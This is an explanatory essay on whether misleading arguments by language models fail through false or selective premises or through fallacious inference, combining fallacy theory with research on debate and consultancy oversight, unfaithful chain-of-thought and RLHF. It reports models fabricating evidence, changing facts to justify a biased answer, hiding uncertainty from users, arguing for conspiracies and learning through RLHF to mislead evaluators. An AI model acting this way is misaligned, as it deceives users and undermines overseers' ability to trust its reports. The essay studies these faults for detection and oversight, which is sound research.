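# False Premises and Fallacious Inference in Misleading Arguments by Language Models

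## What a misleading argument can get wrong, and who judges it

A misleading argument gives people reasons to believe something false. The reasons may be untrue, chosen to hide opposing evidence, or true and fair but insufficient to support the conclusion. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write arguments with any of these faults on almost any subject. One hypothesis is that they mislead mainly through false or selectively chosen reasons and seldom through bad logic. This matters for automatic detection because a program can check logic without information about the world, but it needs such information to check facts.

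### Premises, inference and support

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* defines an argument as a set of statements, the premises, that serve as grounds for another statement, the conclusion. The inference is the step from the premises to the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true.

A valid argument can have false premises and a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives roughly this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. Both premises are absurd, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if they were. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is always true. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion,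 so finding a flaw in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

Most logicians hold that an argument's validity depends only on its form, which is what remains when letters replace the words for particular things. A computer can therefore check validity.

Most arguments about medicine or history are not valid and are not meant to be. Their premises partly support the conclusion, whereas the premises of a valid argument support it fully, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) explains. Huber (2006), in *Logic: inductive*, describes a standard measure of this support, the conditional probability Pr(C|P), which is the probability of the conclusion C given that the premises P are all true. Premises can make a conclusion more probable, so that Pr(C|P) is greater than Pr(C), and still leave it improbable. In the sense that covers both these arguments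 and those meant to be valid, an inference is fallacious when the premises do not support the conclusion as claimed.

### Ten trials of one drug

Suppose researchers ran ten trials of a drug, and three favoured it and seven did not. A fair reader of these results would doubt that the drug works, but there are several ways to argue that it does.

An argument can mislead by misreporting the evidence, as in "All ten trials favoured this drug, so it very probably works." The inference is reasonable, since ten favourable trials out of ten would be strong support. But the premise is false, and someone has to look up the trials to find that out. The same is true of an argument that cites an eleventh trial that never took place.

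Another misleading argument leaves out the trials: "Effective drugs pass safety tests. This drug passed its safety tests. Therefore it is effective." This has the form "All A are F; X is F; therefore X is an A", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the argument that basketballs are round, the Earth is round, and so the Earth is a basketball. A reader who knows no pharmacology can find this fault from the text alone. The first premise is also doubtful, since an effective drug can be too dangerous to use, but the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the premise were true. Passing the test may still be weak evidence that a drug works. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate drugs work and all 20 pass, along with 60 of the 80 that don't work. Then 20 of the 80 drugs that passed are effective, so a pass raises the probability that a drug works from 20% to 25%, which is still far too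 low to conclude that it is effective.

The third way an argument can mislead is through selective premises, and it is the most awkward to deal with. An example is "Three separate trials favoured this drug, so it probably works." The premise is true, and a reader who looks up all three trials will find that the argument describes them correctly. But it omits seven other trials that did not favour the drug, and the reader can discover those only by searching for evidence that the argument never mentions. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. A wary reader might notice that the text doesn't give the total number of trials and ask for it, but the answer lies outside the text. How much three favourable trials should change anyone's mind depends on how the arguer chose them, and probability theory can make that relationship exact.

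A reader can find the flaw in the safety-test argument from the text alone, but has to check facts about the world to find the flaws in the other two. Huber makes the same distinction, saying that whether premises are true depends on the state of the world, while the strength of their support "is supposed to be independent" of it. The boundary between the two failures is real but less sharp than the example suggests. Degree of support is relative to a probability measure, roughly a set of prior expectations, and modern theories accept almost any such measure as logically permissible. Two readers with different ideas of how many trials a drug usually goes through can therefore disagree about the strength of the three-trial argument without either of them making a logical mistake. A reader can also supply a missing premise, such as "these were all the trials", which turns the selective argument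 into one with a false premise.

### Consultancy, debate and validity checking

In research on misleading arguments, a judge is the person or model that must decide which answer is right. This is hard when the judge knows less than the system giving the advice. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, et al., 2023) describes the problem as supervising experts who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. Researchers call the general task scalable oversight. To imitate it, Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories, averaging about 27,700 characters, that the advisers had read and the judges had not. General knowledge was almost no help because the stories were fiction.

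In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, the consultant, who was randomly assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The judge saw the question, two possible answers, and the consultant's messages of up to 1,500 characters, of which up to 500 could be quotes that the system certified as verbatim from the story. The judge could reply and chose when to stop. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the method rewards answers that merely sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge, though chatbots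 aren't normally told to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the judge two advisers who argue for opposing answers. In the science-fiction experiment, each debater had half the consultant's allowance, so the judge read the same amount per round. The quotes in a round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. Unlike a lone consultant, each debater has a reason to quote the passage that the other left out. The method rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Other experiments vary what the judge can do and what the judge lacks. In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judge could question either debater after each round. Carro, Mester and colleagues hid no text from the judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but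 Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before people who were not experts in them, with three turns each of at most 100 words. This setup is closer to the real problem. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) observes that most positive findings come from experiments that deny the judge the reference material, and calls this an artificial barrier.

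A validity checker tests whether conclusions follow from premises, not whether the premises are true. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents one that checks a model's written reasoning one step at a time. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver, a program for deciding logical questions, tests whether the formula follows from what the earlier steps established. If the formula neither follows from them nor contradicts them, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tries again. For instance, getting from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" requires the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The judge receives a list of the premises that the reasoning needs, and each step that failed is labelled as contradicted,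 ungrounded or untranslatable. The listed premises are not guaranteed to be true. Feng and colleagues note that the list might include "the sky is purple", and they use a separate language model as a rough premise checker to judge whether the premises are acceptable. A validity checker can flag the safety-test argument for the drug as invalid, but not the argument from ten favourable trials once somebody writes out the rule that a drug with ten favourable trials out of ten works.

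Debate and consultancy remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Misleading output and the intent to deceive

None of these methods needs to establish what the adviser wanted, though some researchers include intent in their definition of deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu et al., 2025) defines deception as a language model's deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. This presupposes that models have beliefs and intentions, which is disputed. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) leaves intent out and uses a functional definition from the study of animal behaviour, in which deception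 misrepresents the truth in a way that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, usually to the deceiver's benefit. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reserves "strategic deception" for systems that can give true answers and selectively give false ones when instructions or incentives favour it, and suggests calling other falsehoods "misleading output".

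*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates why the difference matters with a machine that uses two coin flips. The first determines whether it trades on insider information, and the second determines whether it discloses the trade. A quarter of the time, the machine will trade and hide the trade without any intent to mislead. Something similar can happen in real models, which choose words partly at random. In tests of two open models, Shkolnikov found false answers even where the model had ranked the truthful answer higher.

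We can mostly set intent aside when asking whether an argument's premises or its inference is at fault, because a false premise misleads the judge whether or not the model intended it to. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *DECOR*, a system that checks a model's response against the facts the model was given. It scores the treatment of each fact under four headings: omission, fabrication or distortion, evasion, and vagueness. Omission and fabrication correspond closely to selective and false premises. No heading covers an invalid step from premises to conclusion, although a shift to an irrelevant topic comes close, so the faults counted under this scheme would mostly be faults in premises, whatever the model had written.

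Many experimenters instruct the model to argue for a wrong answer, so their results show what a model can do on request but are weak evidence of what it tends to do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for conspiracy theories. The standard version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tried to do so in 97% of conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Kenton and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes a milder variant, open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. The judges, also language models, were equally convinced whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one.

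Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, come closer to measuring a tendency to mislead. They trained a small model with an ordinary form of RLHF and never told it to mislead. On one version of a reading task, human evaluators with limited time accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% after.

### What would count as evidence

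The claim to be tested is that when a language model's argument leads a judge to the wrong answer, the fault is usually in false or selective premises rather than in the inference. The most direct evidence would come from readers who looked equally hard for both kinds of fault in the same set of misleading arguments and counted each. If fallacious steps were as common as bad premises, the claim would be wrong.

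The available counts don't fully establish this claim. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) asked models questions that took false claims for granted, then read 240 responses in which two open models had gone along with the falsehood. They found selective or misrepresented facts in 43% of cases and outright fabrication in around 12%. Often, a small factual error early on was followed by coherent reasoning to a wrong conclusion. That fits the claim well, but these categories cover what the models presented as fact and don't measure how many reasoning steps were invalid. Wen and colleagues found evidence on both sides, as their model defended wrong answers by cherry-picking or inventing evidence, but also with arguments that contained subtle causal fallacies.

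Experiments that correct one fault and leave the other would also help. If a model's wrong conclusions stopped persuading people once it had to use true premises, its false premises had probably been what persuaded them. If people were still just as persuaded, selective premises or bad inference would be the more likely cause. Costello and colleagues ran a similar experiment. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the average rise in belief in the conspiracy theory fell from 11.9 points on a 100-point scale to about 4.6. But their instruction asked for "factual veracity/logical accuracy", so it may have improved the model's reasoning as well as its facts. The remaining 4.6-point rise could have come from selective truths, bad inferences, or both.

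## How fallacy theory separates bad premises from bad inference

Counting the faults in misleading arguments requires a rule for deciding whether each fault lies in the premises or in the inference. Philosophers have classified fallacies since Aristotle, but they disagree about whether a false premise makes an argument fallacious. They also disagree about how many unstated premises a reader may add to an argument before judging it. Adding premises can turn nearly every bad inference into a false premise.

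### What counts as a fallacy

In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin reported that nearly everyone since Aristotle had defined a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be valid but is not so". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* splits this into three conditions: a fallacy must be an argument, be invalid, and appear valid. The definition does not depend on whether the premises are true, so the argument about golden toasters that travel in time would not be a fallacy.

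Hamblin called the textbook treatment of fallacies "debased, worn-out and dogmatic", and most later theorists have rejected the definition he reported, that a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not. The definition leaves out begging the question, in which the arguer assumes the conclusion as a premise, because such an argument is valid. It also covers too much, because good inductive arguments are all invalid. An argument from ten favourable drug trials would be a fallacy for any reader who mistook it for a proof. Hansen (2002), in *The Straw Thing of Fallacy Theory*, found scarcely any support for Hamblin's claim that this definition had been dominant.

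Some older writers did count faulty premises as fallacies. Aristotle included deductions from premises that only appear acceptable, and in 1826 Richard Whately set up a class of "material" fallacies for arguments whose logic is correct, including those with premises "unduly assumed". John Stuart Mill went further in *A System of Logic* (1843), which counted two kinds of faulty observation as fallacies. In mal-observation, people mistake an inference for something they have seen, as when they think they watch the sun rise. In non-observation, they overlook evidence against their view. Mill's example was farmers who kept trusting the weather forecasts in almanacs despite their long record of failures. Someone who forgot the seven trials that did not favour the drug would make the same mistake. The safety-test argument breaks a rule of the syllogism, and Mill put such errors in a separate class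 of deductive fallacies.

Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, whose textbook *Logical Self-Defense* first appeared in 1977, replaced soundness with three tests. The premises must be acceptable to the audience, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. A fallacy is an argument that fails one of these tests in a common way. An unacceptable premise can therefore make an argument fallacious, but an acceptable premise may still be false. A reader with no reason to doubt an invented trial might accept it, so this test is a poor substitute for checking that the trial exists.

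Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst widened the definition of a fallacy again. They described an ideal discussion in which two people try to resolve a disagreement, gave it ten rules, and counted every breach of a rule as a fallacy. Their fallacies include threatening an opponent, refusing to defend a claim and using unclear language, none of which requires a false premise or a bad inference. Readers therefore can't use a count of "fallacies" in a model's output to judge how often its inferences fail unless the people counting have said which definition they used.

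### Moving the fault from inference to premise

If an argument is valid and all its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. A valid argument with a false conclusion must therefore have at least one false premise.

Adding one premise can make any invalid argument valid. If P stands for all the argument's premises joined by "and", and C for its conclusion, the added premise is "If P, then C", which logicians call the associated conditional. The argument becomes "P; if P, then C; therefore C", which is valid whatever P and C are about. If P is true and C is false, the associated conditional is false, since it asserts that C holds if P does. In that case, the argument used to have true premises and a bad inference, and it now has a good inference and a false premise, although nobody has learned anything new about its subject.

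Suppose the drug in the safety-test argument doesn't work. Adding "If effective drugs pass safety tests and this drug passed, then it is effective" makes the argument valid but gives it a false premise. A more natural addition would be "Any drug that passes safety tests is effective", which someone could check against the records. This premise is also false, since only 20 of the 80 drugs that passed in the earlier illustration worked.

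When the conclusion is true, this conversion can make an argument technically sound without improving the original reasoning. In elementary logic, "if P, then C" is false only when P is true and C is false. So if the drug does work, the associated conditional is true, and a reader who grants the stated premises has to count the converted argument as sound.

An arguer's words often don't settle which missing premise to add. Whately imagined a man who dwells on his country's distress and concludes that its government is tyrannical. He may be assuming that every distressed country is under a tyranny, which is false. Or he may be assuming that every country under a tyranny is distressed, which could be true but wouldn't prove that the government is tyrannical. Whately thought each listener would supply whichever premise he preferred.

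This is a problem for the hypothesis that language models mislead mainly through their premises, because a coder can make it true by the way they reconstruct the arguments. A coder who always adds the associated conditional as a premise will never find a bad inference, whether a model or a person wrote the argument.

### Whether to supply missing premises

Deductivism is the view that good arguments are valid. Following David Godden, Bermejo-Luque (2020) distinguishes two versions. Evaluative deductivism is the thesis that a conclusion follows from premises only if it follows necessarily, which Bermejo-Luque argues is false. Interpretative deductivism is the thesis that readers do best to treat ordinary arguments as deductive, supplying premises where needed. Leo Groarke defended this second version in 1992 and later answered Johnson's criticisms of his defence.

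One objection to deductivism is that evidence comes in degrees and validity doesn't. A deductivist can reply by moving the uncertainty into the premises. An argument from a sample to a whole population then has an unstated premise that the sample is representative, and any doubt about the conclusion becomes doubt about that premise. This works well for the argument from three favourable trials, because a reader can see from the added premise what to look up. Shecaira (2018), in *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*, makes a narrower case, recommending that people put forward valid arguments with plausible premises when they reason with one another. One can accept this advice about making arguments without reading everybody else's arguments as deductive.

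In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier argues against adding missing premises indiscriminately. She criticizes a textbook by Stephen Thomas, who tells students to add premises until "all uncertainty about the inferences has been eliminated" and then to check whether the premises are true. One objection is that adding the conditional "if P, then C" to an argument from P to C is redundant, because anybody who can judge whether the conditional is true can already judge whether P supports C.

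A more general premise is easier to test, but the arguer may never have held it. Govier's example is Garrett Hardin's argument that if sterilising a woman after her twentieth child is not shocking, we can lower the number until the population is under control. A critic could add the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. That premise is easy to attack, but Hardin didn't state it, and it goes far beyond his subject. Avoiding both the conditional and its generalisations leads to pedantry. Govier tried this on a two-step argument by Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield about Voltaire's attempts to weigh fire, and found that the argument needed at least seven extra premises.

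Countless different premises would also make a given argument valid, so finding a false one in a particular reconstruction does not refute the original. If a reader repairs every argument this way, no fallacies remain, because all arguments become equally good logically and differ only in their premises. Govier points out that people who add premises freely and conclusions sparingly will find few fallacies in ordinary argument, while people with the opposite habits will find many.

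*Trudy Govier's Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation* (Allen, 1990) describes Govier's own policy, in which we first decide what type of argument we have. We then ask whether it fails by the standards of that type, whether another premise would repair it, and whether it is better to regard it as incomplete or fallacious. Allen objects that Govier never says which arguments we should reconstruct as deductive, so she may not avoid the pedantry she complains of.

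Govier has the better case when the goal is to count bad inferences, because a deductivist can never find one. Deductivism is more useful for correcting an argument, because it turns a vague sense that something is missing into a sentence that a person or a program can check.

### Fallacies written out as premises in Missci

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) applies the conversion to real cases of health misinformation. The dataset contains false claims that cite a real scientific publication as proof. Its annotators worked from articles by Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that consults scientists. For each claim, they recorded an accurate premise that the publication supports, the content of the publication that undermines the claim, and a "fallacious premise" that would bridge the gap between the publication and the claim. They labelled each fallacious premise with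 one of nine fallacies. They accepted reconstructions whose premises, if true, would give the claim strong inductive support, and did not require strict validity.

One of the claims was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study found that chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection, but in cell cultures rather than people, and with a different virus, SARS-CoV-1. To get from the study to the claim, a reader has to assume that what works in cells works in patients, and that the two viruses respond alike. Once these assumptions are stated as premises, a fact-checker can challenge each one separately. The finished dataset has 184 arguments with 435 such gaps between study and claim, an average of 2.4 per argument.

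The annotators often found more than one way to fill a gap. For example, a study found that the virus's spike protein hinders the repair of damaged DNA, and somebody concluded that COVID-19 vaccines do the same. One annotator might say that the arguer used "spike protein" ambiguously, for both the viral protein and the one that vaccines produce. Another might say that the arguer falsely assumed that the two proteins behave alike. Glockner and colleagues accept both labels as interchangeable. Where at least two annotators found the same gap, their agreement on its label was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Each annotator, working alone, found 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of an argument.

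The label seems to depend heavily on how someone words the missing premise. GPT-4 chose the right label up to 77% of the time when it received the premise. When it had to write the premise itself, its first choice of label was right for about 32% of the gaps, even though any of the interchangeable labels counted as correct.

The reconstructions also don't show how the original arguer went wrong. Someone who had only skimmed the chloroquine study might not have known that it used cell cultures, in which case they could not have reasoned from cells to patients. Missci is good evidence that people can express real misuses of science as false premises, but it doesn't show whether the original arguers started from false premises, because the annotation method required one for every gap.

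### The requirement of total evidence

The most common label in Missci is the "fallacy of exclusion", which means leaving out important information. In principle it could apply to every gap, because each publication contains something that undermines the claim. Glockner and colleagues therefore told annotators to prefer a more specific label where one fitted. The label is based on the principle of total evidence, which requires anyone making an inductive argument to consider all the available relevant evidence.

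Valid arguments don't need this requirement. If C is true in every situation where P is true, then C is also true in every situation where P and another statement Q are both true, since those are some of the same situations. So new information can undo a valid argument only by showing that a premise is false.

Inductive support is different, and the ten drug trials show how much further evidence can change it. Suppose an effective drug gets a favourable result in 60% of trials and a useless drug in 20%, the trials are independent, and we start with even odds that the drug works. Each favourable result multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each unfavourable result multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or one half. Three favourable trials raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. The other seven trials, all unfavourable, divide the odds by 128, lowering them to 27 to 128, or about 17%.

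The correct answer is 96% for someone who has only the three favourable results and no reason to think anybody selected them. Using that figure is a mistake when the other seven results are available. An arguer who knows about all ten trials and still uses it violates the requirement, but a reader who has no way of knowing about the other seven may reason well and still end up with a false belief.

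It is debatable whether a selective argument is faulty in its premises or in its inference. Mill saw two errors in such arguments, failing to collect the evidence and treating what remained as enough. A practical reason to class them with premise faults is that the way to correct them is to add facts.

### The fallacy fork

Some philosophers doubt that clear-cut fallacies are common enough to be worth looking for. *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) presents a dilemma called the fallacy fork. Under a strict definition, a fallacy is an argument whose premises are supposed to prove or strongly support the conclusion and plainly don't. Such arguments are easy to condemn, but hardly anyone makes them. If we loosen the definition to fit what people really say, we find plenty of examples, but many of them are reasonable.

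The post hoc fallacy is concluding that one event caused another because it came first. Suppose a man takes a homeopathic pill for a cold, feels better three days later, and concludes that the pill cured him. This doesn't prove that the pill worked, but few people would claim it does. They are more likely to mean that the pill probably helped. Someone who eats a wild mushroom, feels sick a few hours later, and blames the mushroom is reasoning in the same way, but sensibly, because mushrooms can contain toxins, whereas homeopathic dilutions have no plausible way of working. Judging either argument therefore requires information that its form doesn't contain, including how likely the outcome was anyway.

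Arguments from missing evidence vary in the same way. Sceptics doubt stories of satanic cults that sacrifice babies because no bodies have been found, and creationists doubt evolution because some intermediate fossils are missing. Boudry and colleagues point out that the two arguments differ in how likely we would be to find the evidence if the hypothesis were true. That probability is high for the bodies but low for the fossils, because fossils form only under rare conditions.

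Boudry and colleagues think van Eemeren and Grootendorst's approach faces its own version of the fork. In a televised presidential debate, the candidates are trying to win votes, not to resolve their disagreement. Either the rules of the ideal discussion don't apply to them, or the rules apply and prohibit most of what the candidates reasonably do. Boudry and colleagues propose only to treat a suspected fallacy as a reason to ask for the missing details. A judge in consultancy, who can question the adviser, is well placed to do that.

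Many readers were unconvinced. Boudry reports that the sceptic Steven Novella told him to "get out more", and that others wrote of abundant evidence for fallacies in real life. These readers were appealing to experience, and neither side offers a count from a representative sample of arguments. Govier had already answered a similar doubt from Maurice Finocchiaro, who suspected that fallacies exist mainly in the minds of logicians. According to Allen, she replied that bad textbook chapters on fallacies don't show that there are no fallacies outside textbooks. That seems right. The fork itself also doesn't show that most inferences are good. In Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, Boudry describes a continuum between strong and weak arguments, and an argument can be very weak even if nobody could condemn its form in advance.

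The fork affects how we should interpret a low count of fallacies in text by language models. If clear-cut fallacies are rare in all real argument, a low count wouldn't distinguish models from people or show that the models' inferences were strong. Readers would have to compare models with people arguing about the same questions, and judge how strongly the premises support each conclusion as well as look for textbook fallacies.

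### A coding rule

A workable rule is that the fault lies in the inference when the stated premises would not support the conclusion as claimed, even if they were true and left out nothing that would change the verdict. The fault lies in the premises when only outside evidence reveals it.

To apply it, a coder writes down the stated premises and the conclusion, including any word such as "probably" that shows how strong the support is meant to be. The coder adds a missing premise only if the rest of the text commits the arguer to it. Otherwise the conversion described above could eliminate every bad inference. The coder then grants the premises, assumes they are complete, and asks whether they support the conclusion as strongly as the arguer claims. If not, the inference is at fault. Afterwards the coder checks the premises against outside evidence and searches for omissions, so an argument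 can be faulted for both its inference and its premises.

Under this rule, the argument that misreports ten favourable trials and the argument that mentions only three both have a premise fault. The safety-test argument has an inference fault, and also a premise fault if the coder discovers that some effective drugs fail safety tests.

Several kinds of case stay ambiguous:

- **Words with two meanings.** If "spike protein" means the viral protein throughout, the conclusion about vaccines doesn't follow. If it covers both proteins, the premise goes beyond what the study found.
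- **Background knowledge.** The man with the homeopathic pill reports true events, and the fault is visible only to someone who knows that colds usually clear up by themselves. The rule makes this a premise fault, since he left that fact out, but many logicians would call it a bad causal inference.
- **Begging the question.** The inference is valid, and outside evidence may show nothing wrong with the premise except that nobody could accept it without already accepting the conclusion.
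- **Hints.** An arguer who mentions that a critic is on a drug company's payroll, and leaves it there, may have stated no conclusion at all.

How a mistake is classified also depends on how much of its reasoning the model states. If a model writes "Any drug that passes safety tests is effective", the coder records a false premise, but if it draws the same conclusion without that sentence, the coder records a faulty inference. A model that spells out its reasoning could therefore show more premise faults and fewer inference faults than a terse one that makes the same mistakes. The safest way to handle doubtful cases is to do the tally twice, counting them all as premise faults the first time and all as inference faults the second. If premise faults are still the majority in the second tally, that result doesn't depend on how the coder classified the doubtful cases.

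## What misleading arguments by language models contain

Researchers who have read misleading arguments by language models sorted them into their own categories, and usually looked harder for either false premises or fallacious inference than for the other. Some also published the arguments, so we can apply the coding rule directly to a few examples.

### Responses that support false claims

Sathyanathan and colleagues drew the 240 responses they read from a larger experiment. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and presented each claim to the models in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to a demand. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile, the neutral version asked the model to verify it, while the demand told it to compile a report confirming the claim. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, set to medium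 reasoning effort, responded accurately to 79% of the neutral questions about false claims but only 30% of the demands.

The sample contained 30 failures each from GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at each of the four levels that took the claim for granted. The analysis covered both the answers and the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases. In 82% of those, the model then made small factual errors while gathering supporting evidence, and later steps built on the errors. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 112 of the 240 responses, or 47%. Responses with such errors could also contain selective facts or fabrications, so this figure overlaps with the 43% and 12% for those faults.

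Almost all the fabricated evidence appeared in responses at the two most insistent levels, where the user asked for an article or report. These responses made up half of the sample, so the models invented evidence in roughly a quarter of them.

Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that the false facts survived because factual reasoning gives a model weaker signals of error than mathematics or logic, where it can detect a wrong step and go back. The models seemed less likely to backtrack after introducing an unsupported fact.

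However, the task makes faults more likely to be in the premises. Many of the claims were simple matters of fact. For example, a model that wrongly places the Nile west of the Sphinx needs only one easy step to reach the wrong conclusion. An argument that a policy will work, or that a drug is worth its side effects, has more steps where the inference can fail.

### Facts changed to fit an answer

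Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, came closer to coding both faults. They studied chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They asked each question in both directions, such as "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?", in separate conversations. If a model answers Yes to both, at least one answer is wrong.

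Models from six developers answered each question in 4,834 such pairs ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general bias towards Yes or No on questions of that kind. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed a small amount of extra thinking, to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

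Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, compared the lengths of the novels *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*, and consistently put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it usually put that book at 800 pages or more. When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600. It could therefore answer Yes to both questions with correct arithmetic, but the first answer was wrong because it relied on a false premise.

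Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model label the patterns in each unfaithful pair, and a pair could receive several labels. The table shows the rates for the nine models with more than 50 unfaithful pairs.

| Pattern | What happens | Median | Range | Fault under the coding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact inconsistency | The model states different facts for the two questions | 68% | 14–99% | Premises |
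| Argument switching | The model applies a different standard or line of reasoning | 41% | 8–78% | Depends on what the model states |
| Answer flipping | The final Yes or No contradicts the reasoning before it | 50% | 18–94% | Inference |
| Other | Includes invalid and missing steps | 2% | Under 1% to 27% | Mostly inference |

In their summary, Arcuschin and colleagues compare only changed facts and switched arguments, across eight models. In the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs had changed facts without switched arguments, 18% had switched arguments without changed facts, and 45% had switched arguments with or without changed facts. These figures make false premises look like the main problem, but they exclude answer flipping. Arcuschin and colleagues describe answer flipping as less prevalent, but their rates for individual models are often high. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extra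 thinking, 94% of unfaithful pairs had flipped answers and only 14% had changed facts.

Arcuschin and colleagues warn against treating these labels as a formal taxonomy, and report only moderate agreement on the finer categories. A flipped answer is unlikely to mislead an attentive reader, who can see that the reasoning supports the opposite answer. In the models that contradicted themselves least often (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a little extra thinking), all the labelled pairs had changed facts, and few or none had flipped answers. That is only a few dozen pairs, but it fits the idea that false premises remain after a model has stopped making obvious errors of inference.

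The models may have settled on an answer before reasoning, but this is less certain. Reversing a question might instead lead a model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because some pairs had the same facts but different arguments. They also found that a simple statistical tool could partly predict one model's leaning towards Yes or No from its internal activity before the reasoning began. This uncertainty has little effect on counting faults, since a wrong page count is a false premise either way.

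Like the models that Sathyanathan and colleagues studied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning. It dated the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* before or after 1999, depending on which would let it answer Yes. It expressed uncertainty about the dates in 32% of its reasoning texts, but never in the answers that a user would read.

### True premises about a river and a salt flat

One of the switched arguments is a good test of the coding rule. The Ajay River is in India, at about 23 degrees north, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24 degrees south. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the salt flat lies south of the river, and it wrongly answered No 126 times. One of its arguments, closely paraphrased, was:

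- The salt flat is in Argentina, and the river is in India.
- Argentina and India are on different continents and very far apart.
- Therefore neither place is south of the other in any meaningful sense, and the answer is No.

The argument has an inference fault because both premises are true but don't support the conclusion. Two places can be far apart and on different continents while one is still south of the other. The argument also omits the latitudes, so a coder could record selective premises as well.

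If the model had written "Places on different continents can't be south of one another", the coder would have recorded a false premise instead. When the question was reversed, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the latitudes and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs, so it had the relevant facts and could reason from them.

Models have fewer facts to misreport in mathematics, where Arcuschin and colleagues found bad inferences that looked like proofs. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students, and examined only solutions with correct final answers. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one pair of values for *a* and *b* with *n* = 2, which didn't work. It then wrote that "careful examination" showed no solutions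 for any *n* of 2 or more.

The answer, *n* = 1, is right, but one failed attempt can't rule out infinitely many cases. The claim of a careful examination is also untrue, at least in the written solution, so this argument has a false premise too. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it classified the step as invalid. These solutions don't lead anyone to a false answer, but they show that a model can present an inference as much stronger than it is.

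### Models trained or told to mislead

Wen and colleagues compared arguments that a version of Meta's Llama 2 wrote before and after RLHF, but they give no frequencies. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes.

The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Evaluators found some of the earlier inventions nonsensical or irrelevant, and the later ones more convincing. Before RLHF, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the model argued more consistently, and its causal fallacies became harder to spot. RLHF therefore seems to have made both invented evidence and faulty reasoning less visible, but the comparison doesn't show which misled the evaluators more.

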